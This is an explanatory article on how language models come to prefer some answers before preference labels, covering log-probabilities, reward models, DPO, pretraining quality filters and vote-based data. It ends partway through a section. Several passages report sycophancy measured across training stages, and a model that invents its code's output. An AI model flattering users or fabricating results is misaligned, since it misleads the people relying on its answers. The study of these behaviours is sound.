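# What Language Models Treat as a Good Answer Before Any Preference Labels

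## How a model can rank answers before anyone has labelled them

A language model is a program that takes some text and gives a probability to every token that could come next, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Developers first train it to predict the next token across an enormous collection of text. They later turn it into an assistant, partly by using records of which of two answers a person preferred. Those records may not be the only source of what an assistant treats as a good answer, because a model that can give any text a probability can already rank any two answers before a person compares them. Researchers keep finding regularities in this early ranking, which can favour familiar wording, claims credited to a professor, or agreement with the user. These are "tastes" only in the sense that the model consistently gives such answers a higher probability.

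Neither "Love" nor "Freedom" is the correct answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) put this question and 53 variants of it to two small open models from 2024, Google's Gemma 2 2B and Meta's Llama 3.2 3B, and measured the probabilities of 82 nouns as answers. Psychologists had already sorted the nouns into "communion" words, about relationships (love, family), and "agency" words, about individual goals (freedom, success). In the versions that had only been pretrained, Gemma ranked the communion words higher than Llama did, and Llama ranked the agency words higher than Gemma did. Half of the prompts asked for the *worst* thing ever, and there the pattern flipped. A greater frequency of "freedom" in Llama's training text would not explain the flip, because it should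 have raised the word's ranking under both kinds of prompt. The comparison between models does not establish whether either one ranks "love" above "freedom".

### Log-probability and perplexity

For a one-token answer the probability is a single number. For a longer answer, each token has a probability given the question and the tokens before it, and the probability of the whole is the product. Products of many small numbers are awkward, so people work with the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum:

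$$\log P(y \mid x) = \sum_{j} \log P(y_j \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{j-1})$$

Here *x* is the question, *y* the answer and *y_j* its *j*-th token. Log-probabilities are zero or negative, and values closer to zero mean higher probability. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1, the answer's probability is their product, 0.025, and the natural logarithm of that is about −3.7.

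Each additional token can only lower the total log-probability, so ranking by the total puts long answers at a disadvantage. The usual fix is to divide the total by the number of tokens. Perplexity, which is lower for more familiar text, is the exponential of the negative of that average. In the example it is about 3.4, as if the model had been choosing among 3.4 equally likely tokens at each step.

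### The training stages in order

*Pretraining* comes first and uses by far the most tokens. One fully open example is Olmo 3, a family of models that the Allen Institute for AI published along with their data and intermediate checkpoints. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that they pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, followed by 100 billion tokens of *mid-training* on selected data, which deliberately included some instructions, and then a shorter stage on long documents. The result is a *base model*.

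A base model has only learned to continue text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of "What is the capital of France?", which a base model may well continue with "What is the capital of Germany?", since lists of questions are common on the web. The model contains the knowledge needed to answer, but it doesn't yet reliably follow a question with an answer.

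*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) teaches the model the format of an answer. Developers collect example questions with answers they want imitated, then continue training the model to predict the next token on these examples. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose recipe became the template, used roughly ten thousand examples, by Lambert's account. Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used about a million, most written by other language models.

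*Preference labels* come next. The model produces two answers to the same prompt, and a rater (a person or another AI model) marks the better one. These labels are cheaper than good example answers, but noisier. In the InstructGPT work, two raters agreed 72% of the time, according to figures collected in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022).

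A *reward model* turns the labels into a score for any answer. Developers usually take the SFT model, attach a small layer that outputs one number, and fit it to the labels under an assumption known as the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here *r* is the score and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A lead of one point corresponds to a 73% chance that a rater picks the higher-scoring answer, and a lead of two points to 88%. Fitting adjusts the network to make the observed choices as likely as possible. The predictions depend only on differences between scores, so adding ten points to every answer to a given question changes none of them. A score on its own therefore doesn't measure how good an answer is.

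In the last step of the classic recipe, *reinforcement learning*, the model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a popular shortcut, known as DPO. It has the same mathematical goal but trains the language model directly on the labelled pairs, without a separate reward model.

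Many recipes have since added reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics. Lambert describes recipes of 2026 that train several specialist models and then merge their skills into one model. Because the leading companies do not publish full details, much of the evidence on models' early preferences comes from smaller open models. All training after pretraining is called *post-training*.

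### Why the starting model's leanings carry forward

If reinforcement learning simply maximised the reward, the best possible result would be a model that produces the single highest-scoring text every time. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse, and they list cases from translation to code generation where something close to it happened. The standard remedy is a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

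$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{start}}\big)$$

The model under training is π, and π_start is the model as it stood before this step. The KL divergence measures how far the probabilities of one have drifted from those of the other, and β sets the price of drifting. This problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues use as the starting point for DPO:

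$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\; \pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)\; \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Z(x) only makes the probabilities sum to one. An answer's new probability is its old probability times a factor that grows with its reward.

The consequence for tastes is easiest to see with two answers *a* and *b*, because then Z(x) cancels:

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{new}}(b)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{start}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(b)} \times \exp\!\left(\frac{r(a)-r(b)}{\beta}\right)$$

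Suppose the starting model favours "Love" over "Freedom" by four to one. If the raters had no opinion and the two rewards are equal, the second factor is one and the odds after training are still four to one. If the reward for "Freedom" is one point higher and β is 1, "Love" stays ahead, but only by about 1.5 to one. With β at 0.1, the same one-point difference puts "Freedom" ahead by more than five thousand to one. The starting model's leaning therefore survives when the rewards are equal or when their difference is too small, relative to β, to reverse it. Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the starting model as the prior belief and the reward as the evidence, so weak evidence changes the prior only slightly.

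The starting model in this formula is normally the SFT model, so the formula protects a leaning from pretraining only if that leaning survives SFT. It protects leanings that SFT introduced just as well. The solution also describes perfect optimisation, which real training only approximates.

Reinforcement learning can preserve a model's earlier abilities even without a KL penalty, although the mathematics, taken literally, predicts collapse, with the old odds erased. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) describes training a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics, science questions and tool use with no KL penalty and a reward that registered only success or failure. As accuracy on the new task rose, scores on unrelated older benchmarks barely moved. When the model was trained to the same accuracy with SFT, it lost much of its earlier ability. The paper's explanation is that reinforcement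 learning reweights answers sampled from the model itself, so it tends to end at the working solution closest to the original model, while SFT pulls the model toward whatever answers the developers supply, however distant. The study measured skills rather than tastes, but the mechanism ought to apply to both, which would make SFT the stage most able to overwrite what pretraining left.

### Four measurements of "quality"

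When a paper reports that a model prefers one answer to another, its authors may have measured any of four things.

The simplest method is to rank answers by the probability the model gives each one. This works on a base model without any instructions. Its weakness is that the model learns from what people write, and people write things for many reasons besides their being right. In *Surface Form Competition*, Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) asked the early model GPT-3 about the most populous nation in North America. It gave "USA" a higher probability than "Canada", but when they changed "USA" to "U.S. of A.", "Canada" had the higher probability. The probability of an answer is split among all the ways of wording it, so a rare wording gets only a small share.

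Dividing each answer's probability by its probability after a neutral lead-in removes much of the effect of wording. This raised the largest GPT-3's score from 33% to 58% on one science quiz but lowered it by ten points on another.

Common misconceptions cause a similar problem. Rafailov and colleagues imagine a misconception that half of all people believe. A good predictor of text should give it a high probability, but an assistant should not assert it half the time. A high probability therefore means that the text is likely to appear in that context. To treat it as a judgment of quality, one has to rule out common wording, short length and wide belief as the reasons the text is likely.

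The next measurement is the *verdict*, which we get by showing the model two answers and asking which is better. This is also a probability, but of the token "A" or "B" after a question about the answers. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared the two methods on six models of the time, asking for instance which word should follow "The keys to the cabinet". Reading the probabilities directly generally worked as well as asking or better, and the two methods agreed less as the question became less like next-word prediction. Song (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, found both methods accurate across 21 open models. But a model's verdicts matched its own probabilities no better than would be expected from its similarity to a nearly identical model, so asking is evidently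 a separate test and not a way to read the model's probabilities.

The newest comparison shows that asking for a verdict can sometimes work better than comparing probabilities. Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, tested 17 instruction-tuned models on sentences that differ only in stress. After "Who did Phil give a book to?", for example, capitals on SENATOR fit and capitals on BOOK do not. Probabilities were again more accurate than verdicts in the small models, but in three of the larger Gemma 4 models, a forced choice between the two sentences was much more accurate. Pasternak suggests that models seldom use capitals or boldface for stress unprompted, so the unusual style distorts the probabilities. A verdict avoids this because the unusual text is in the prompt and the model only has to choose a letter. Consistent with this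 explanation, replacing the capitals with random symbols reduced accuracy by probability proportionally more than accuracy by forced choice.

A third approach is to *insert a cue and see how far the answer moves*. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, ask a multiple-choice question once plainly and once with a sentence such as "I think the answer is B" in front. The *gap* is the lead of the model's own answer over B in log-probability. The *push* is how much of that lead the sentence removes:

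$$\text{push} = \text{gap}_{\text{without cue}} - \text{gap}_{\text{with cue}}$$

A *flip* occurs when B becomes the top answer, which requires a push at least as large as the original gap. Most earlier studies counted only flips, which can be misleading. Suppose a sentence pushes two models by 2 units each, and their original gaps were 1 and 4. Only the first model flips, although the sentence influenced both equally. Yao and colleagues call the original gap the model's *firmness*. In the open models they tested, post-training multiplied the typical lead over the runner-up by two to twenty. A drop in flips after post-training may reflect only this larger lead.

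Finally, one can *build a reward model on the language model* and read its scores. Christian and colleagues score every token in the vocabulary as an answer to a question and look at the top and bottom of the list. Unlike probabilities, scores do not have to sum to one, so "USA" and "U.S. of A." can both score well. But the scores reflect both the raters' labels and whatever the reward model inherited from its base model. Separating the two requires comparing reward models built on different base models but trained on the same labels.

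The four measures can disagree about the same pair of answers without any of them being faulty. A correct answer in clumsy English may have a low probability and still be judged the better one. How easily a cue can overturn that verdict depends on the size of the gap between the two answers, and the reward score depends on how much the raters minded the clumsiness.

### Three places a taste could come from

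A model's taste in answers could come from the training text, the post-training recipe or the raters. The text could teach a model to favour confident answers, for example, if people who write confidently are more often right or more often copied. The recipe consists of the developers' decisions, above all which example answers go into supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Raters could introduce a taste by rewarding it, knowingly or not. The source of a taste affects who is responsible for it as well as how to fix it. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) points out that tracing sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) to preference labels attributes it to what users like, while tracing it to SFT data attributes it to developers.

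Some open projects release a checkpoint after every training stage, so researchers can run the same test on each one. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) covers 741 checkpoints from 30 lineages, most of them taken during pretraining. If a preference is already present in the base model, it probably came from the pretraining text. If it first appears after SFT, the SFT recipe is the likely source, and if it first appears after preference training, the raters are. On a test of flattering personal advice, for instance, Yang and colleagues scored the small open model SmolLM3 at 41% as a base model, 77% after SFT and 74% after preference training, which suggests that the increase came from the SFT recipe.

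However, this inference is weaker than it looks. Mid-training can expose a "base" model to instructions and answers. SFT answers often come from other models. Lambert names GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B among the sources for Tülu 3, and OpenAI and Meta had both used preference data on their models. A preference attributed to SFT may therefore come from people who rated answers for an earlier model. The apparent origin can also depend on how the preference is measured. Yao and colleagues list studies that variously place the start of sycophancy in pretraining, instruction tuning and preference training. They attribute part of the disagreement to flip rates, which change whenever a model becomes firmer, even if the user's opinion influences it exactly as much as before.

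## Judgments of quality built into the training text

When a base model already shows a preference, the likely source is the pretraining text. Developers discard most of the web before training starts, using some standard of what good text looks like, so the remaining text isn't a representative sample of what people write. For GPT-3, that standard was based partly on Reddit votes, while for several newer corpora it came from assistant models that had already been through post-training.

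### How a quality filter works

The raw material is usually Common Crawl, a public archive of web snapshots that goes back to 2007. A lot of it is menus, advertising and gibberish, and the archive is too large for anyone to read through. So developers choose a *reference set* of text they consider good and train a small classifier to tell it apart from a random sample of web pages. They then run the classifier on every page in the crawl and drop the pages with low scores.

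GPT-3's filter, from 2020, was a logistic regression:

$$P(\text{reference} \mid \text{page}) = \sigma\Big(b + \sum_k w_k\, n_k\Big)$$

Here *n_k* measures how often the *k*-th word or short word sequence occurs on the page, *w_k* is its learned weight, *b* is a constant and σ is again the logistic function. A weight is positive when the word or sequence is typical of the reference set. People call the result a quality score, but it estimates how likely the page is to have come from the reference set and doesn't take into account whether the page is true.

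GPT-3's reference set consisted of books, Wikipedia and WebText. OpenAI had built WebText for GPT-2 from pages linked in Reddit posts with at least three karma (roughly, net upvotes), as Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) recount in *The FineWeb Datasets*. Reddit's voters therefore indirectly helped define quality for GPT-3.

Some developers use perplexity instead. They train a small language model on the reference text and keep the web pages whose text it predicts best, so one model's log-probabilities determine the next model's training data. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) points out that such a filter keeps pages that resemble the small model's training text and tends to remove minority dialects.

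### Whose writing the GPT-3 filter kept

In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the GPT-3 filter from its published description and ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high-school newspapers. The genre is roughly the same everywhere, and they could use each school's ZIP code to add census data.

Articles from larger schools, and from urban, wealthier and better-educated areas, got higher scores, though each effect was small. A doubling of local home values was associated with about one extra point out of 100, as was a 17-percentage-point rise in the share of adults with a degree. Together, the school and neighbourhood factors explained 14% of the variation in scores between schools.

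Topic and style mattered more. Among opinion pieces, those about Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food. Doubling the length added nine points, and using "I", "we" or "you" subtracted five.

The filter's scores also had little to do with other standards of quality. Articles from factually reliable and unreliable news outlets scored about the same. On essays from an English-language exam, the filter's scores barely correlated with the examiners' marks (0.12) and depended much more on the essay question. Essays on whether advertisements oversell products scored much higher than essays on whether to travel in a group, a question that invites personal stories. Pulitzer-winning poetry and plays scored below fan fiction.

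Gururangan and colleagues didn't train a language model on the text that passed the filter, so they didn't test whether a model would pick up the filter's leanings.

### Filters that look for an assistant's answers

Reference sets have since shifted from encyclopedias toward answers. In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) compared several reference sets by training a 7-billion-parameter model on the pages each one selected. The model averaged 35.7 across 22 tasks with Wikipedia as the reference, and 37.5 with an approximation of GPT-3's mix. The highest score, 41.0, came from combining OpenHermes 2.5, a synthetic dataset of instructions and answers for training assistants, with high-scoring posts from ExplainLikeImFive, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The team kept only the top 10% of pages, and looser cut-offs did worse.

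This filter keeps the pages whose wording most resembles an assistant's reply or a popular Reddit explanation. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) examined the top and bottom of the ranking and suggests that the classifier may have learned to treat news articles, and other text not in question-and-answer form, as low quality. If so, it would nearly reverse GPT-3's filter, which relied on WebText, a dataset full of mainstream news.

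Li and colleagues found that human judgments of a page's quality were of limited use in choosing training data, and they selected their filter by benchmark scores instead. Benchmark questions have right answers, so this method gives the filter some connection to correctness, even though it scores pages only on their wording.

FineWeb-Edu is a Hugging Face corpus selected using an assistant model's judgments. Penedo and colleagues had Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a post-trained model from Meta, rate 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. The prompt awards points for relevance to school curricula, coherence, a clear style and resemblance to a textbook chapter, but none of its five criteria mentions accuracy. The researchers then trained a regression model that needed much less compute to imitate the ratings, and used it to score their entire 15-trillion-token FineWeb corpus. They kept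 the pages that scored at least 3, which contained 1.3 trillion tokens, less than a tenth of the original corpus.

So a post-trained model's judgment shapes the next base model before that model is trained on any preference labels. This cycle may already have repeated, since Penedo and colleagues say that Meta used the same technique on the unpublished corpus for Llama 3 itself.

Llama's ratings may pass on only some of its preferences. Llama gave each page one number in answer to a narrow question that the developers wrote. Those numbers can pass on preferences about register, tidiness and structure, but it's harder to see how they could pass on a habit of agreeing with the user, because most web pages have no user to agree with.

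Later recipes combine these methods. *MiniCPM4* (2025), the report on a family of small models, describes a filtering classifier whose positive examples include the two sources that Li and colleagues used, pages that a language model rated highly, and textbook-style text written by models. The classifier's decisions then become training examples for its next version. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) found that for German, several passes over a small, strictly filtered corpus beat one pass over a larger, less strictly filtered one, with gains even after seven passes. By contrast, *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) argues that filtering helps mainly by removing bad pages at scale, and that small "golden" subsets lack diversity.

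### From the corpus to the model's probabilities

Penedo and colleagues supply one of the few direct links between a filter and what a model finds likely. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models that were identical except for their training text, and measured perplexity on text from other sources:

| Text | Trained on FineWeb | Trained on FineWeb-Edu |
|---|---|---|
| Research papers | 32.3 | 23.4 |
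| Reddit | 23.8 | 29.9 |
| Tweets, white-aligned English | 98.5 | 192.4 |
| Tweets, African American-aligned English | 246.9 | 575.1 |

The educational filter made the model better at predicting academic prose but worse at predicting casual writing. Perplexity roughly doubled on both sets of tweets, rising somewhat more on the African American set, where it was already much higher. The filter also raised accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, from 33% to 37%.

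The dialect gap is consistent with *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025), in which 13 of 16 automated filters were more likely to remove African American Language than mainstream white English. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as a reference, so the older kind of reference set isn't always worse for dialect. The paper estimates that 0.03% of documents in FineWeb and 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu are in African American Language. These estimates are rough, because human annotators checked some of the documents that the detection program had flagged and found no features of the dialect in more than half of them.

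A model trained on textbook-like pages could plausibly rank a textbook-like answer first, but the perplexities don't show this because they were measured on texts with different content. A proper test would give both models the same answer in two styles. The inference is even weaker for length. A filter that keeps longer pages changes how long documents tend to be, but that doesn't mean the model will give the longer of two answers a higher probability.

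### What upvotes measure

Votes on question-and-answer sites come even closer to preference labels, because people are choosing between answers to the same question. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, used them that way on purpose. For an answer on Stack Exchange, a network of such sites, with *u* net upvotes, they defined

$$\text{score} = \mathrm{round}\big(\log_2(1+u)\big) + \begin{cases}1 & \text{if the asker accepted it}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

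and set the score to −1 if *u* was negative. An accepted answer with 10 upvotes gets 4, and so does an unaccepted one with 20. They paired answers with different scores, which gave 5.8 million training pairs. Another 1.1 million came from Reddit comments, and 1.4 million from Wikipedia passages before and after an editor undid suspected vandalism.

One experiment added a training stage on pairs ranked by crowd votes, after ordinary pretraining and before fine-tuning on small sets of labels for other tasks, such as judging summaries. With only 500 labelled pairs for the new task, the extra stage clearly helped models above about a billion parameters, which shows that crowd votes contain some information that is useful for other tasks.

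However, the voters' exact ranking may not be what carries over. Transfer improved by about five points, again with 500 pairs, when the researchers taught the model simply that A is good and B is bad, rather than that A beats B. They argued that a model that learns a detailed ranking from one site has to unlearn it for the next task. Transfer was poor when they trained on the comparisons alone, without also training the model to predict the better text. They suspected that the model was relying on "trivial" features such as length and word frequency.

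There is good reason to think that votes contain such features. *The myopia of crowds* (Burghardt, Alsina and colleagues, 2017) analysed votes in 250 Stack Exchange communities and found that an answer's position in the list and the screen space it filled helped to predict which answer got the vote, more strongly when there were many answers. These could be signs of real quality, since the site puts high-scoring answers at the top. Acceptance is stronger evidence, because voters were more likely to choose an answer after the asker had accepted it than before, although the only visible change was the acceptance mark. The formula above therefore probably counts acceptance twice, once as the bonus point and again through the votes it attracts.

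*Content Quality vs. Attention Allocation* (2024) found that the first 30% of comments in Reddit mental-health forums received more upvotes than their extra time online could explain. *Factors Influencing the Popularity of a Health-Related Answer* found that longer answers on a Chinese site received more votes, and that each additional image was associated with a vote rate about 49% higher.

None of these studies checked whether the popular answers were wrong. The closest evidence comes from moderators of AskHistorians, a strictly run history forum on Reddit. They said visitors mostly upvote comments that are attractive and fit their biases, while more accurate comments get fewer votes, according to interviews cited in *Deliberate Exposure to Opposing Views and its Association with Behavior and Rewards* (2024). Askell and colleagues had considered AskHistorians and ExplainLikeImFive to be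 among the highest-quality forums.

An ordinary base model doesn't go through this extra stage and may never see a vote count. Votes affect it mainly because developers use them to choose which pages to keep, as with WebText and the ExplainLikeImFive filter. It is an open question whether the model then ranks answers as the voters would, and we can't settle it by examining the corpus.

### How clean is a base model?

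Since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, people have been posting its replies online, and later web crawls include them. When a newer base model continues a conversation between a user and an AI assistant, it will most likely imitate the assistant replies found on the web, including habits that came from preference training. Raters can thus influence a model that was never trained on preference labels.

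Nobody outside the companies can say how large this effect is. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) treats OpenAI's davinci-002 as a relatively "clean" base model and says that training on other models' output can't be ruled out for Llama and Mistral, which doesn't establish whether such training happened or how much.

Mid-training is a better-documented route. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) reports that the mid-training mix for OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, contained 17 billion tokens of FLAN, a collection of language tasks rewritten as instructions. Olmo 3 was also trained on instructions during mid-training, before the release that Ettinger and colleagues call Base.

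Some assistant-like behavior in a base model can arise without such a source. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) examined tuned versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and found a direction in their internal activity that corresponds to behaving as an assistant. When pushed along that direction while completing descriptions of themselves, the base versions mostly described helpful human characters. The paper concludes that the direction becomes associated with being an AI later, in post-training. Both models date from 2024, however, so their training text may have included some transcripts.

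The best models to compare depend on which part of training is suspected of influencing the result. For mid-training, the best comparison is between Olmo checkpoints from just before and just after it, because both have already been trained on any transcripts from the web. Olmo 3's tendency to yield to users rises sharply when instruction data enters its training. For a filter, the best comparison is between matched models trained with and without it, like the FineWeb models that Hugging Face has released.

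Older web text is less likely to contain chatbot transcripts. Li and colleagues took all their text from crawls before 2023, when ChatGPT was at most a month old, but their best filter then selected pages that resembled assistant data. Their Wikipedia-filtered model avoids both problems. However, it scored 27% on MMLU, where random guessing would score 25%, so it would be a poor subject for any test that asks a model which of two answers is correct.

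## Theory: when a model's probabilities amount to a reward, and what preference training does with them

A base model assigns a probability to every possible answer, however its developers filtered the web. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) claim in *Generalist Reward Models* that these probabilities already contain a reward model, so developers could skip collecting preference labels. Their argument treats pretraining as inferring people's goals from what they write.

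### From next-token prediction to a reward

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that would explain a given behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning looks for behaviour that earns a given reward. Here the behaviour is writing. The state *s_h* is the prompt plus the tokens written before step *h*, and the action *a_h* is the next token.

Many rewards explain the same behaviour (a reward of zero everywhere explains anything), so the standard approach assumes that writers maximise their total reward plus a bonus for keeping their choices varied. The weight of the bonus is α. The best such writer picks tokens with probabilities

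$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\big(Q(s,a)/\alpha\big)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\big(Q(s,a')/\alpha\big)}$$

The *Q-function*, *Q(s, a)*, is the reward for writing token *a* now plus the highest total reward the writer can expect afterwards, including the bonus. A language model's last layer produces one number per token, called a *logit*, and the same formula turns these logits into probabilities.

When Li and colleagues put this solution back into the inverse problem, what remains to be maximised is

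$$\sum_h \Big[ Q(s_h,a_h) - \alpha \log \sum_{a'} \exp\big(Q(s_h,a')/\alpha\big) \Big]$$

Each term is α times the log-probability of the token the writer chose, so maximising the sum is ordinary next-token training. A model that has learned to predict text has therefore solved the inverse problem, and its logits, multiplied by α, act as the Q-function.

To get from Q back to a reward, write *V(s)* for the second term in the brackets, which is the value of being in state *s*. The reward for one token is its Q-value minus the value of the state it leads to. Since Q − V equals α log π, this is

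$$\hat r(s_h,a_h) = \alpha \log \pi(a_h \mid s_h) + V(s_h) - V(s_{h+1})$$

Adding this up over a whole answer makes the sum telescope: the value subtracted at each token comes back with a plus sign at the next one. After the last token there is nothing left to earn, so only the first value survives:

$$\hat r(x,y) = \alpha \log P(y \mid x) + V(x)$$

*V(x)* is the same for every answer to the prompt *x*, so it doesn't affect their order. The recovered reward therefore ranks answers exactly as their total log-probability does.

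### Is frequent text good text?

Theorem 1 in the paper bounds how wrong this reward can be. If a rater chooses between two answers by the Bradley–Terry formula, replacing the true reward with the recovered one changes the rater's choice probabilities by at most αHε/2. *H* is the length of the answers in tokens, and ε is the model's largest error in log-probability for any token at any position. Because ε is a maximum, a single badly predicted token can make the bound very loose. If writers use some token once in a thousand times and the model gives it a probability of one in two thousand, ε is at least 0.69. With α at 1, the bound then exceeds 1 for answers of three tokens or more, which makes it uninformative because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1.

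A better-trained model would shrink ε, but the theorem would still depend on its main assumption, that the people who wrote the text were optimising the true reward plus a bonus for variety. Under that assumption, a better answer is more frequent by definition. But any body of text is optimal for some reward, because the logarithm of the text's own frequencies is always such a reward; spam, for example, is optimal for a reward that favours spam. So the derivation shows that a reward can be read off the model, but it only assumes that the reward is worth having.

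If 80% of writers repeat a misconception and 20% give the truth, each in a single fixed wording, the recovered reward is higher for the misconception by α log 4, or about 1.4α. Quality filters also change the reward. A filter multiplies the frequency of a kind of text by its chance of surviving, which adds α times the logarithm of that chance to the text's reward. Text that survives nine times as often as an alternative gains about 2.2α relative to it, whether or not it is more accurate. The assumption is more plausible for supervised fine-tuning, where developers choose the answers on purpose, but the model then recovers the developers' reward.

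### Totals and averages

Length causes trouble even when nobody is wrong. Take two answers to the same question:

| | Tokens | Probability of each token | Total log-probability | Mean per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 20 | 0.5 | −13.9 | −0.69 |
| Answer B | 100 | 0.8 | −22.3 | −0.22 |

The short answer has the higher total log-probability because it is about 4,700 times likelier as a complete text, but the long one has the higher mean per token because its wording is more predictable at every step. The theory supports using the total, and dividing by length is a practical correction that is not part of the derivation.

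However, the total can favor one kind of answer over another even when writers choose both equally often. Suppose half of all writers answer a question with "Yes" and half with a careful paragraph, no two paragraphs alike. "Yes" has a probability of one half and each paragraph has a tiny one, so the recovered reward is far higher for "Yes" than for any of the paragraphs.

In their experiments, Li and colleagues discount later tokens instead of using the plain total or the mean, reasoning that early tokens influence the rest. On their main benchmark, the first token has a weight of 1, and each later token has 0.93 times the weight of the one before, until the weight reaches its minimum of 0.03 around the fiftieth token. With these weights, the log-probabilities above give −7.6 for A and −3.4 for B, so the long answer now scores higher.

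Discounting also breaks the telescoping sum, because the intermediate values *V* no longer cancel when neighbouring tokens have different weights. Next-token training doesn't determine those values, since adding the same number to every logit at one position changes *V* there without changing any probability. The score in the experiments therefore depends partly on values that training left arbitrary, and the theorem doesn't cover that score.

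### What the benchmarks show

The discounted score does well all the same. RM-Bench is a test in which a reward model has to pick the better of two answers. Its easy pairs give the more elaborate style to the better answer, and its hard pairs give it to the worse one. Li and colleagues scored the answers with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and also asked the same model for verdicts:

| Accuracy (%) | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
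|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score from the model's probabilities | 86.9 | 74.4 | 49.4 | 70.2 |
| Same model asked whether one answer is good | 70.7 | 65.3 | 57.8 | 64.6 |
| Same model asked which answer is better | 70.3 | 62.3 | 51.7 | 61.4 |
| Best trained reward model in the comparison | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |

On average, the score matches a reward model trained on labels. In the hard column, where style favors the worse answer, the probabilities do no better than chance, and asking the model whether each answer is good works better. The trained reward model is also misled by style, so this weakness isn't peculiar to probabilities. The score's advantage comes from chat questions, where it reached 84.7%. In mathematics and code it got 56.7% and 53.2%, below the best trained models.

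Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is a post-trained model, so its probabilities already reflect example answers and preference data. These numbers therefore don't show that pretraining alone produces a good reward. To support the paper's title claim, the same test would have to work on the untuned version.

The reward also changes with the instructions in the prompt. On pairs of answers written for different professional fields, the model picked the academic answer 77% of the time when its instructions described an academic setting and 30% when they described entertainment. Because one paragraph of instructions can reverse the preference, it is hard to say that a model has a single reward.

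Li and colleagues also prove that reinforcement learning on this reward has a better worst-case error bound than plain imitation. When a model imitates, one odd token leads it into unfamiliar text, where it makes further mistakes, so the bound on its total error grows with the square of the answer's length. After reinforcement learning, the bound grows only in proportion to the length. For a 100-token answer, the length contributes a factor of 100 instead of 10,000. But these are upper bounds, so the smaller one doesn't prove that the model actually makes fewer errors. Repeating the process also brings no further gain, because the new model is already optimal for the reward that one would extract from it.

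Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B this way raised its average on five mathematics benchmarks from 33.0 to 38.8. In the sample the paper prints, the original model sets up the problem correctly, then switches to Python code and invents the program's output. Training a model on its own probabilities pushes it towards outputs that were already likely, so some of the improvement may come from eliminating such digressions. The paper compares the result only with the untrained model, so the cause is uncertain. The paper also warns that a model could reward itself for false or harmful answers that fit the patterns it has learned.

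### Does a reward made of probabilities cling to wording?

A less favourable view of such rewards comes from Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* They study a slightly different quantity, the implicit reward that DPO trains:

$$r_{\text{implicit}}(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)}$$

An *implicit* reward model measures how much more likely an answer has become since preference training began. An *explicit* reward model, the usual kind, computes its score from the network's internal representation of the prompt and answer. Both can start from the same language model and train on the same labels with the same objective, yet earlier studies found that the implicit kind ranks new answers less accurately.

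One popular explanation was that an implicit reward model has a harder task because it can only raise an answer's reward by becoming more likely to produce it. Razin and colleagues prove this explanation wrong. The model can score correct answers above incorrect ones by a margin δ without making them more than exp(δ/β) times likelier. If that factor is 10 and the model initially produced a correct answer once in a billion attempts, it can learn to recognise correct answers reliably while still producing one only once in 100 million attempts.

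They confirmed this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Such cycles are easy to check but hard to find. An implicit reward model built on the small base model Pythia-1B distinguished valid cycles from invalid ones 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for an explicit reward model, but it failed to produce any valid cycles.

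Their own explanation comes from working out how one labelled pair changes the reward of some other answer. To keep the mathematics tractable, they hold the internal representations fixed. For an explicit model, the change is then proportional to

$$\big\langle h_{\text{other}},\; h_{\text{chosen}} - h_{\text{rejected}} \big\rangle$$

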